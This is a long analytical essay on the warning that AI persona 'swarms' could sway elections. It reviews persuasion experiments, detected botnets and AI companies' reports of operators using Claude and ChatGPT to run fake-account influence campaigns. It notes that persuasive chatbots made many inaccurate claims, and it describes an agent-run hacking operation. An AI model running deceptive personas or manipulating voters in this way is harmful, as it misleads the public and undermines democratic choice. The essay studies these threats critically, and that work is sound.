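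AI can give groups different versions of reality without a swarm. Li and colleagues let models retrieve articles from various countries' state media before answering questions about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media had published the articles, most strongly when the articles were written in English for foreigners. Waight and colleagues compared answers in Chinese and English, and their findings suggest that people who ask the same model about the same government can come away with different impressions depending on the language they use. Neither study shows that this makes communities more hostile.

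Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that swarms could move people from holding anti-democratic views to acting on them. They cite an experiment by Centola and colleagues in which participants who changed the name they gave a face risked only a little money. Someone who joins an attack on an election office risks prison, so the experiment is a weak basis for this claim.

In the paper's most extreme scenario, the public would begin with small but growing doubts about an electoral commission, a court or a statistics office, and end up accepting a postponed election. People might also accept the rejection of a certified result, especially if deepfakes showed invented civic leaders calling for it.

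A swarm can spread doubt, but only someone in power can postpone an election, and courts, officials and the army would have to go along with it. A foreign swarm is therefore most dangerous where local politicians already want an excuse for a delay. Those politicians could also run a swarm themselves.

In their paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues argue that the risk is greater where conflict has already weakened trust in institutions, as in Mali and Ethiopia. The damage could extend beyond elections if people began to ignore public-health advice or refused to take part in peacebuilding. Limited internet access offers some protection, since only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region were online in 2025. However, journalists, officials and religious leaders are more likely to be online, and they could pass a false story on by radio or word of mouth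 to listeners who would have even less chance of noticing that it began with fake accounts.

Governments could use fear of swarms to justify emergency measures. Alyukov and colleagues cite evidence that alarm about disinformation increases support for repressive policies. A government that expected to lose an election could claim that a swarm had corrupted the campaign, and voters who had heard that swarms are almost impossible to detect would have trouble disproving the claim.

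## Can such campaigns change votes?

Most of the alarm about the *Science* article concerned elections. Yet the article cites only one study of whether an influence operation changed votes, and that study detected no effect from Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign. Since late 2025, larger experiments have shown that conversations with AI can change people's political opinions, sometimes by a lot. But the researchers measured what people said or did in paid surveys, not how they voted.

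### Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,496 Americans who agreed to have their survey answers linked to their Twitter accounts. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them three times between April and October 2016, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers also collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed, and picked out those from accounts Twitter later identified as Russian.

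The researchers estimated that about 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the Russian posts. But 1% of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of all exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent's feed contained none. Self-described strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the posts mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

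Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their views more. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and people's positions on eight policy issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or their voting. They estimated that exposure had lowered the vote for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

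The top of that interval is close to Trump's lead of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, and Clinton would have needed to win other states as well. The researchers take this as a sign that the posts did not decide the election. However, a voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so a switch by just under 0.4% of voters would have been enough to produce Trump's lead there. The results make a large effect very unlikely, but they don't rule out one big enough to matter in a very close state.

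The study has other limits, which Eady and colleagues acknowledge. They could see which posts were available in a person's feed, but not which ones the person read. They did not randomly assign people to see Russian posts, and they studied only Twitter. The *Science* paper summarises the study as finding no effect on "opinions or turnout", but the study's main analysis does not treat turnout separately. It combines staying at home with switching to Trump or to a third party in one measure.

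### Too little labour or too little attention?

Schroeder and colleagues see Russia's 2016 campaign as an example of the limits of human labour. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that, at the campaign's height, a team of 400 people published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week. An LLM could write that much in a few hours, and could also write for audiences the campaign hardly reached.

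Sceptics can use the same data to argue that the agency's main problem was a lack of readers, which more writers might not have solved. About 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian posts in people's feeds, so most of the accounts contributed very little. By election day, 75–80% of exposure came through retweets by ordinary users, whom the agency could not control. Any additional accounts might have gone unread too. Even ten times as many Russian posts would have amounted to about 40 a day in the average feed, compared with 106 from the news media.

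The 2016 data can't separate these explanations, because the agency had both a limited staff and a limited audience. AI can ease the staffing limit. After adopting AI, the state-backed outlet studied in *Generative propaganda* (Wack and colleagues, 2025) published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. The articles remained as persuasive as before in a survey experiment, but the experiment guaranteed every article a reader, and sceptics think propagandists lack readers. The study also did not measure votes.

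### What AI can do in a conversation

The *Science* paper cites a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand as evidence that LLMs can change deep-seated beliefs. About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds of messages. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. This is impressive because such beliefs are hard to change. But the AI was arguing for the truth, with people who had agreed to talk to it, and they were not discussing how they would vote.

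Two larger projects on politics appeared in December 2025, one in *Science* and the other in *Nature*. Rand worked on both, though the swarm article cites neither. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the *Science* paper, reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted about nine minutes and, in the average set-up, moved people 9.4 points towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that a model with every advantage they had tested would move people 15.9 points, and would move those who initially opposed its position 26.5 points. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained.

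The models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with checkable claims. In the most persuasive set-ups, almost 30% of these claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

When the researchers used a second model to pick the most promising replies, a small open model that almost anyone could run became at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. An operator would therefore not need access to the best commercial systems. The findings on personalisation give less support to the *Science* paper, which predicts that swarms will benefit from tailoring messages to each audience. Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored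 messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, these experiments tailored arguments to individuals and did not test whether a persona who seems to belong to a community has more influence there.

Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. If the second, larger study is right, a persona would have more influence on someone it talked to at length than on each of the many people who only read its posts.

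*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes experiments in which people talked to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 people took part in the US experiment, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about two or three points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later.

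Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Kamala Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked to a chatbot that supported her, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points among those whose chatbot supported him. In Canada, the increases were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. The increase for Poilievre fell to 2.5 points when the researchers told the chatbot not to use facts and evidence. Across countries and models, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

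The biggest shifts in opinion, of ten points or more, came in Massachusetts, where voters were considering the less familiar question of whether to legalise psychedelic drugs. This fits the suspicion that a swarm would have the most influence on a new local issue.

Rand told Scientific American that the two projects go against the common belief that changing people's minds about politics is extremely difficult. That holds as long as people are willing to have the conversation. The participants in Lin's experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Someone who thought they were talking to a neighbour might be less guarded, but might also pay less attention.

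### Would a disguised AI persuade as well?

Several of the same researchers worked on *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and were offered prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It also did better than the canvassers, and no individual human was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

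The AI's usual messages were almost 300 words long and appeared in under a second. When the researchers then limited it to the length and speed of a person, about 55 words with an average delay of 92 seconds, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

A swarm persona posing as a neighbour can't send 300 words of statistics in under a second without looking odd, so it would lose most of the advantage that chatbots have shown in experiments. It might still persuade as well as a trained debater, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

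The same team contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A swarm could try to make up for this by repeating its arguments for months. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Persuasion* that the effect of one short article or video can last up to a week, but calculated that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of people to detect how the effects of repeated exposure add up. The *Science* paper's main concern, slow influence over time, is therefore very hard to test.

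### From opinions to actions

Elections depend on who votes as well as what people think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models encourage people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

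The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The researchers compared only 15 set-ups in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate link between the two effects. But they also found that opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

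An operator could gain votes by getting sympathetic people to the polls, without changing anyone's preference. In Lin's US experiment, a chatbot that supported someone's preferred candidate raised their stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points. Chatbots that supported the other candidate did not detectably lower it, which is mildly reassuring about the voter suppression foreseen in the Science paper. These results concern intentions, though, and voting can take much more effort than stating an intention or signing a petition.

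### AI in the 2024 elections

Schroeder and colleagues cite the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States as evidence that AI-supported election interference is already happening. People used AI in all four campaigns, but some of these uses were not interference, and the use of AI does not by itself show that it changed any of the results.

After Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics company Foxconn, left Taiwan's presidential race, a fake recording appeared in which he endorsed another candidate. Microsoft attributed it to a group linked to China. YouTube removed it before many people heard it, and Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing opposed, won the election. In the United States, a political consultant arranged calls to thousands of New Hampshire voters in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November instead of voting in the January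 primary. Biden won the primary, although his name was not on the ballot.

Political parties were behind much of the AI use in India and Indonesia. Indian candidates called voters using clones of their own voices, and one party showed an AI-made speech by a leader who had died in 2018. Deceptive videos also circulated in which Bollywood actors appeared to criticise Prime Minister Narendra Modi. In Indonesia, the Golkar party released an AI-made video of the late dictator Suharto, and Prabowo Subianto, a former general, softened his image with an AI-made cartoon of himself. He won with almost 59% of the vote.

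These results can't show what AI contributed. Prabowo might have won easily without the cartoon, and the call might have reduced Biden's margin. Meta reported that AI-made material accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. That suggests AI was a small part of the misinformation on Meta's platforms, though fact-checkers can count only what they recognise. Above all, these cases mostly involved single recordings, videos and images, so they are weak evidence of what thousands of coordinated personas could do.

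### Why sceptics expect little

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that people were exaggerating the danger of AI-made misinformation. Their main argument is about demand. The internet already contains far more false material than anyone could read, and most people see little of it. Those who see a lot tend to look for it, often because it fits their beliefs, and they can already find plenty. If so, making misinformation cheaper to produce won't greatly increase how much people consume.

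They also doubted that better fakes would make much difference. Propagandists could already make convincing ones, but an old photograph with a false caption is often enough. And even with a model that can write a message for an individual voter, propagandists still need accurate information about that voter and a way to reach them. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay applied similar arguments to elections. They stressed that people's votes depend on many things besides what they see online, including party loyalty and the state of the economy.

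*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that getting people to see a message usually matters more than improving it. A popular post may reach a hundred times as many people as a typical one, but a very persuasive message is rarely ten times as persuasive as an average one. LLMs are mainly good at writing, so they help more with improving messages than with getting them seen.

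Evidence from ordinary campaigns also supports the sceptics. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Campaigns have such small effects even though they test their messages. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments in which US campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The ads differed only slightly in how persuasive they were, so a swarm might gain little from testing far more messages. People in most persuasion experiments hear one argument without a reply, whereas real voters also hear from the other side.

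These arguments give good reason to doubt that a flood of AI-made articles would decide an election, but they are weaker against swarms. People have to choose to visit a fake news site, whereas a persona can comment under a post about school closures that parents are already reading. Its comments also don't need to contain misinformation if the aim is to make a view look popular. Personas can therefore partly avoid the problem of demand, but they still need an audience, and a platform can push their comments to the bottom of the page.

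### When small effects are enough

One reply to the sceptics is that even small effects can matter in very close elections. Clinton lost Wisconsin in 2016 by about 22,700 votes (Hoodline, 2026). Wisconsin Public Radio's *Racially-targeted voter suppression ads likely decreased 2016 election turnout* reports that online ads discouraging people from voting probably did reduce turnout that year. The researchers do not claim that the ads decided the result in any state. Eady and colleagues studied Twitter posts rather than these ads, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

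A campaign can also gain votes without changing anyone's mind, by raising turnout among its supporters. Northeastern Global News (2026) describes a national experiment in which researchers texted voters during the 2018 US midterm elections. The messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points. At that rate, a campaign that texted a million of its own supporters might gain about 2,500 votes. The effect was much smaller than those in the AI experiments, probably in part because, unlike them, this experiment took place in a real election.

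A campaign could also damage trust in an election without changing the result. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian operation may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. A field experiment around Houston tested whether information could raise trust among about 148,000 sceptical conservatives. Roughly half received videos, texts, television spots and postcards about how officials protect elections, but the campaign did not make them more trusting, according to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*. Distrust may be hard to repair, or messages from strangers may do little to change trust in either direction, which would also limit a swarm's effect.

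### From exposure to votes

The water referendum shows how much depends on reach. Suppose 20,000 people vote, and the firm's personas try to win them over in conversation. The number of votes that switch is:

*V* = *N* × *r* × *e* × *k*

- *N* is the number of voters.
- *r* is the share who have a real conversation with a persona.
- *e* is the share of those people who switch to the firm's side.
- *k* is the share of that effect left on polling day.

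The least certain value is *r*. An AI assistant texted 1.1 million people before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that the texts led to more than 10,000 conversations, or about 1% of the people contacted. Personas in local groups might engage a larger share, so the table also includes 5% and 20%.

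The lowest value of *e* is 2%, close to the US results in Lin's experiment. The highest is 10%, based on the Massachusetts ballot question. This is generous, because a ten-point rise in average support does not necessarily mean that ten more people in every hundred switch sides. *k* is one third if the conversations take place a month before the vote, and 1 if they happen just before it.

| | Cautious | Middle | Very favourable to the firm |
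|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who have a conversation | 200 (1%) | 1,000 (5%) | 4,000 (20%) |
| Share who switch | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Effect left on polling day | One third | One third | All |
| Votes switched | About 1 | About 17 | 400 |
| Change in the margin | About 3 | About 33 | 800 |

In the most favourable case, the firm could overturn any defeat narrower than 52% to 48%. In the cautious case, its secret campaign would gain a single vote. The first gain is 300 times the second, and reach accounts for more of that difference than either of the other two factors.

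These figures leave out people who only read the personas' posts. If 10,000 voters saw the false majority and one in 200 switched as a result, the firm would gain another 50 votes. That rate is a guess based on political ads, which have an effect of under one percentage point. The figures also leave out any backlash and any response from the other side.

By the same calculation, a large election is harder to swing. Reversing the 2016 result in Wisconsin would have required about 11,400 people to switch sides. If 2% of conversations succeeded, that would have taken about 570,000 conversations just before the vote, or 57 times as many as the AI assistant had there in 2026. Florida in 2000 would have taken far fewer. George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, so 269 switches, or about 13,500 conversations at the same rate, would have reversed the result. But nobody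 could have known beforehand that Florida would be that close.

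## Has anyone found an AI swarm in use?

The calculations about the water referendum assume that the firm has a working swarm. Nobody has publicly shown that a real campaign has one. In January 2026, Kunst told WIRED he was "pretty sure" that someone was testing the technique, but in October Schroeder and colleagues acknowledged that they had no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating on a large scale.

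Both statements could be true, since a government or company could run a small trial without outsiders noticing. The October statement is also consistent with a campaign in which agents do most of the work under light supervision. Such a campaign would be at level three on the authors' scale, above AI-written content (level one) and personas that people direct (level two), but below swarms that revise their own goals (level four).

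### Botnets that used AI

Researchers found an early case because its operator was careless. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase that ChatGPT used when it refused requests. Most people who had posted it were talking about ChatGPT. But some accounts had posted refusals by mistake, and many of these accounts promoted the same three dubious websites. The researchers then searched for links to those sites and found 1,140 accounts, which they called the "fox8" botnet.

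The accounts used stolen selfies, and they followed and replied to one another. Yang and Menczer suspect that a simple program decided how often each account posted, replied or retweeted, while ChatGPT wrote the text. The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency and had an average of 74 followers. They had separate personas, which puts them on the second level, but ChatGPT was not running the campaign.

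The Russia-linked bot farm that US authorities disrupted in July 2024 was more political. Its operators used a program called Meliorator to create personas in bulk and automate their actions, such as posting and liking. The farm's 968 accounts on X also belong on the second level, unless the software could do more than investigators described.

*Digital Yard Signs*, a report from Clemson University, describes a network of at least 686 AI-run accounts that tried to influence the 2024 US election with more than 130,000 posts. Schroeder and colleagues also cite a report on a pro-government network in Rwanda that used AI on X. These cases show that political operators adopted LLMs quickly. But a large number of posts doesn't show that the accounts adapted to their audience or worked out tactics together.

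### What companies say they can do

Leaked documents from the Chinese firm GoLaxy, released by a Vanderbilt University institute, describe something closer to a swarm. In *Puppets or partners?* (2026), Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues say the firm's "Smart Propaganda System" collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles of political targets and generates large amounts of content. They also say the documents record campaigns against Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and around Taiwan's 2024 election.

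If GoLaxy's system also changed its messages in response to people's reactions, it could reach the third level. But a company's internal documents may describe what it hopes to sell, and it is unclear how much of the work its software did without supervision. The Hong Kong campaign also took place two years before ChatGPT came out, so agents like those in the *Science* article can't have run it.

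404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* reports that the American start-up Doublespeed openly advertises a service to "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts" and uses physical devices to make the activity look human to platforms' algorithms. The company did not answer 404 Media's questions, and the outlet could not establish exactly how the service works. Marcus and colleagues treat GoLaxy and Doublespeed as signs that this kind of manipulation is becoming an industry. The two companies are good evidence that people want to buy and fund such tools, but it isn't possible to tell from an advertisement how independently the accounts act.

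### AI personas in real conversations

Puma Shen, a Taiwanese legislator who campaigns against Chinese disinformation, told the Guardian in January 2026 that AI bots had become more active on Threads and Facebook over the previous two or three months. He said they overwhelmed people with claims that were impossible to check, and encouraged young people to stay neutral in the dispute with China. This sounds like the patient persuasion described in the *Science* warning. But it is one politician's account, and readers couldn't tell from the posts whether software or a human manager had chosen the tactics.

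More is known about the AI personas on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, because researchers at the University of Zurich ran them. The AI commented as various invented people, including a trauma counsellor. The researchers said they had checked every comment by hand before posting it. That is much closer control than a swarm's operator would keep, so the personas belong at most on the second level. However, the forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them.

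### The closest match

The closest published case to a swarm is probably one in *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic banned a customer that seemed to be selling influence campaigns to clients in several countries. The customer had more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own political leanings. It used Claude to write the accounts' replies and to decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. According to Candid.Technology, the campaigns supported or opposed European, Iranian, Kenyan and Emirati interests.

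This operation had several of the features in the October definition of a swarm. It ran many personas, kept them consistent over time and directed them towards shared goals. It also adapted in a limited way, because Claude responded to other users' posts. But Anthropic describes Claude as an "orchestrator" that applied the clients' objectives, and does not report that the agents divided up work among themselves or revised their tactics based on what worked. The operation therefore falls between the second and third levels.

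The campaign's reach is hard to judge. Anthropic says the accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, or hundreds per persona, but liking a post can count as engagement, and the person who wrote it may never notice. None of the content went viral, but that doesn't mean the campaign failed, because the operator seemed to want long-term engagement and mostly promoted moderate views. No one has published evidence that the campaign changed anyone's opinion.

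| Case | What the software did | What people did | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox8 | Wrote posts and replies, and apparently followed preset rules | Wrote the prompts and rules | 2 |
| 968 accounts on X | Created personas and carried out assigned actions | Set up and directed the personas | 2 |
| GoLaxy | Reportedly profiled targets and generated content | Unclear | Unclear, possibly 3 |
| Doublespeed | Advertised bulk posting through physical devices | Unclear | Unclear |
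| Accounts in Taiwan | Reportedly discussed politics with users | Unclear | Unclear |
| Zurich's Reddit personas | Wrote comments | Checked every comment | At most 2 |
| Network run with Claude | Wrote replies and chose how each account reacted to posts | Set the goals and built the system | Between 2 and 3 |

### Large operations, little autonomy

The campaigns that OpenAI exposed in 2026 were less automated, although one was much larger. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help editing reports on "cyber special operations". These reports referred to hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. The staff also ran Chinese AI models on their own equipment. The number of people involved suggests that AI agents could not yet do most of this work.

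One of its campaigns targeted Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help plan it, but the operators apparently went ahead without it. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts within days. The campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had no more than four views each.

OpenAI exposed two more Chinese operations in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The people behind one probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. They asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. They also planned to build believable personas and test different topics on different audiences, which resembles parts of the *Science* scenario. But people directed the work, and most of the posts got little or no response.

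The operation with the most impact, a Russian campaign in Latin America, used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it was the first campaign OpenAI had disrupted that reached Category 5 on a six-level scale of impact. The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. But local employees produced much of what the campaign's fake research centre published, apparently without knowing that Russians were behind it.

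An Iranian operation exposed at the same time used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which got few likes or replies. OpenAI wrote in its report that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

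In another Russian operation, a user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and six X accounts each posted one. The most successful tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers and got more than 150,000 views. The least successful came from an account with 827 followers and got 57 views. OpenAI concludes that follower numbers probably mattered more than the AI-written text, though the tweets weren't identical, so this isn't a clean experiment. A swarm of new accounts would have the same problem of starting with few followers.

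Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, described the company's October 2025 findings as "new tools to do the same old job", according to WPTV's *Evolution not revolution*. OpenAI has a commercial reason to play down how much its models help such operations, but the details of these cases support him. Anthropic's threat intelligence lead, Jacob Klein, has said that authoritarian states are using AI for influence operations "today", as TNW reports in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. This is compatible with Nimmo's view because a state can use AI heavily without letting it run a campaign.

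### Cyborg propaganda

Mixed teams of people and AI could, for example, produce what Kunst and colleagues call "cyborg propaganda", in which real people use their own accounts to post messages that a central AI system has written for them.

An organiser might start with an instruction such as "Oppose the new tax bill". An AI system turns it into thousands of different posts, using each participant's background and past writing to imitate their voice. Participants approve and publish the posts, perhaps in return for points or money. Other software tracks the response, so the organiser can change the instruction and the AI can learn from the most successful posts. The organiser may also let the AI look for divisive issues and draft the instructions.

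This differs from a botnet or a troll farm because the people are real, and from ordinary campaigning because readers can't see that the messages have a common source. Supporters holding identical signs at a rally are obviously acting together, but 5,000 differently worded posts look like independent opinions.

Kunst and colleagues say that such systems already exist. Act.IL, an earlier and less automated app, organised volunteers to spread political messages until 2022. LogiVote is a better example. It generates a different comment for each user to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. The evidence on LogiVote comes from investigative reporting by a journalist who appears to be one of the paper's co-authors, so independent confirmation would be useful. The paper also cites GoLaxy, but that is a poor fit if the company's system is built around AI personas, as Marcus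 and colleagues say.

It is debatable how deceptive cyborg propaganda is. In the water referendum, the firm needed 401 fake personas to turn 300 supporters out of 1,000 into an apparent majority. Suppose it instead found 401 residents who favoured the sale but had never said so online, and sent each of them a comment to post. Readers would see the same 701 supporters out of 1,401, but all of them would be real people. The total could still mislead readers if just as many silent residents opposed the sale but had no app to organise them. Readers also wouldn't know that one company had written 401 of the comments.

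Kunst and colleagues take the case for such systems seriously. An app could help people who find it hard to put their views into words, or let scattered local activists compete with paid advertising. In a dictatorship, thousands of people could post at the same moment, making it harder to punish any one of them. But the authors argue that this defence works only if four conditions hold:

- Poor groups can use the system on roughly the same terms as rich ones.
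- Participants can see who is behind an instruction, who is paying and why.
- Participants can make real changes to the text.
- The organiser is identifiable and has to disclose its activities as other political spenders do.

They say commercial systems fail on all four counts. That is plausible, since companies design these products for speed, but the paper relies partly on promotional material, which can't show how often participants rewrite a post.

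Practical reasons besides local knowledge suggest that hybrids will appear before swarms. A real person already has friends and a posting history, which an AI persona would have to build up or fake. Schroeder and colleagues add that human operators can supply strategic judgement. A company can also sell the tool openly as campaign software, and a platform will hesitate to ban a voter for expressing an opinion. The main drawback is that the organiser has to recruit people. According to Kunst and colleagues, this gives campaigns a reason to ask participants about the political views of their friends and neighbours.

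The Russian campaign in Latin America broadly fits this forecast, because unwitting local employees gave it credibility that software could not. It wasn't cyborg propaganda in the narrower sense, since the employees did much of their own research. Hybrids may also persist instead of giving way to swarms. If they work well and stay legal, some operators will have little reason to replace their human participants.

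### What missing evidence can show

Investigators have found no clear example of a swarm, which could mean that there are none or that swarms are hard to detect. Yang and Menczer thought fox8 was probably "the tip of the iceberg", since other operators might be more careful. They also warned that Twitter's decision to end free data access for researchers could make it impossible to find more botnets like it. AI companies can watch for abuse of their own models, but they can see much less when operators run open models on their own computers, as the Chinese operation did.

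Failure to find a swarm is stronger evidence that none is operating if investigators were likely to detect one. If someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a swarm is operating, the failure to find one should lower that estimate to about 44% if investigators had a 20% chance of detecting an active swarm, and to about 17% if they had an 80% chance.

The failure to find a swarm is stronger evidence against there being many swarms than against there being one. If investigators have a 10% chance of finding any given swarm, a single swarm has a 90% chance of going undetected. With 20 swarms, the chance that all of them go undetected is about 12% if the detections are independent, and higher if the swarms all hide the same way. Large swarms should also be easier to find than small ones, because they need more accounts and interact with more people who might become suspicious.

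Investigators can also learn about an operation through leaks and employees' mistakes, not only by spotting fake accounts. The GoLaxy documents leaked, and the Chinese official revealed his colleagues' methods by asking ChatGPT to polish his reports. A swarm would have fewer employees to make such mistakes, but it would still need some, as well as software and money.

Anthropic has also caught a highly autonomous hacking operation. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes hackers who had groups of Claude agents do 80–90% of the tactical work. This makes it harder to argue that nobody has found influence swarms because agents can't yet run a long covert operation. It also shows that an AI company can detect such an operation when the operators use its model. Influence operators may have decided that people are still better at winning an audience, or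 they may be using models that nobody else can monitor.

The evidence makes it unlikely that many large swarms are running on the main commercial models, but it does much less to rule out a few small ones on private models. The Zurich personas posted on a real forum and remained secret until the researchers chose to reveal them.

### What would count against the warning?

The *Science* paper describes a danger that may develop, so the lack of a confirmed swarm in 2026 does not prove the paper wrong. But its warning cannot be tested if supporters treat every failure to find a swarm as proof that swarms hide well.

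With a platform's help and suitable ethical safeguards, researchers could test how well investigators detect swarms by planting harmless ones without telling them where. If the investigators caught nine out of ten planted swarms but found no real ones through several major elections, that would be strong evidence that such campaigns were rare. The test swarms would have to be as varied as those a determined operator might build, because investigators could otherwise become good at catching only the researchers' designs.

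If leaked budgets and reports showed that several well-funded groups had tried autonomous agents and gone back to human staff, this would undermine the claim that swarms are much cheaper or faster. A single failed trial would be less convincing, since the group might have used a weak model or designed its system badly.

Finding a real swarm that achieved very little might weaken the warning more than any other discovery. Investigators might obtain the records of a third-level campaign and learn that its agents had adapted for months, yet had attracted no more readers than a troll farm with the same budget and changed no more people's sense of what their neighbours believed. Swarms would then exist, as predicted, but there would be much less reason to fear them more than earlier operations.

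## Where did the 2028 forecast come from, and how has it held up?

Much of the alarm in January 2026 was about the US presidential election of November 2028. Schroeder and colleagues do not mention that date in the main text of the *Science* article. They write only that "the next few years" give people a chance to prepare before important political events. Marcus and colleagues do not name a year in their essay either.

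The 2028 date came from press interviews. Kunst told WIRED that swarms might not matter much in the November 2026 midterms, but that someone would very likely use them to disrupt the 2028 presidential election. The Guardian put 2028 in the subtitle of Booth's interview with Schroeder and Kunst, but worded the claim more weakly, saying the technology "could be deployed at scale". If no swarm appeared in 2028, Kunst's forecast would be wrong, but the Guardian's claim would still hold because one could have been deployed.

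UBC's press release, *AI swarms could hijack democracy*, added a nearer date, saying that researchers think "the next election could be the proving ground for this technology". The phrase seems to come from the last sentence of the *Science* article, where it means almost the opposite. Schroeder and colleagues hope that upcoming elections could become a proving ground for democratic control of AI if governments and platforms act now. The UBC release also says that full-scale swarms "remain theoretical".

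### Possible, used or decisive

Coverage of the forecast tends to conflate three claims: that swarms will work by 2028, that someone will use one in the campaign, and that it will change who wins. The word "disrupt" makes these claims easy to confuse, since someone can use a swarm to try to disrupt an election and fail.

The claims can have very different odds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance that swarms will work by 2028, a 70% chance that someone will then use one in the presidential campaign, and a 5% chance that a swarm in use will change the winner. The chance that a swarm is used is then 63% (0.9 × 0.7), but the chance that one changes the winner is only about 3% (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.05). So a reader can accept Kunst's forecast and still think a swarm is very unlikely to change who becomes president.

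| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Swarms will work by 2028 | Agents run hundreds of personas among real users for months while people only set the goals | Well-funded teams keep trying, but their personas drift off message, lose their accounts or need constant help |
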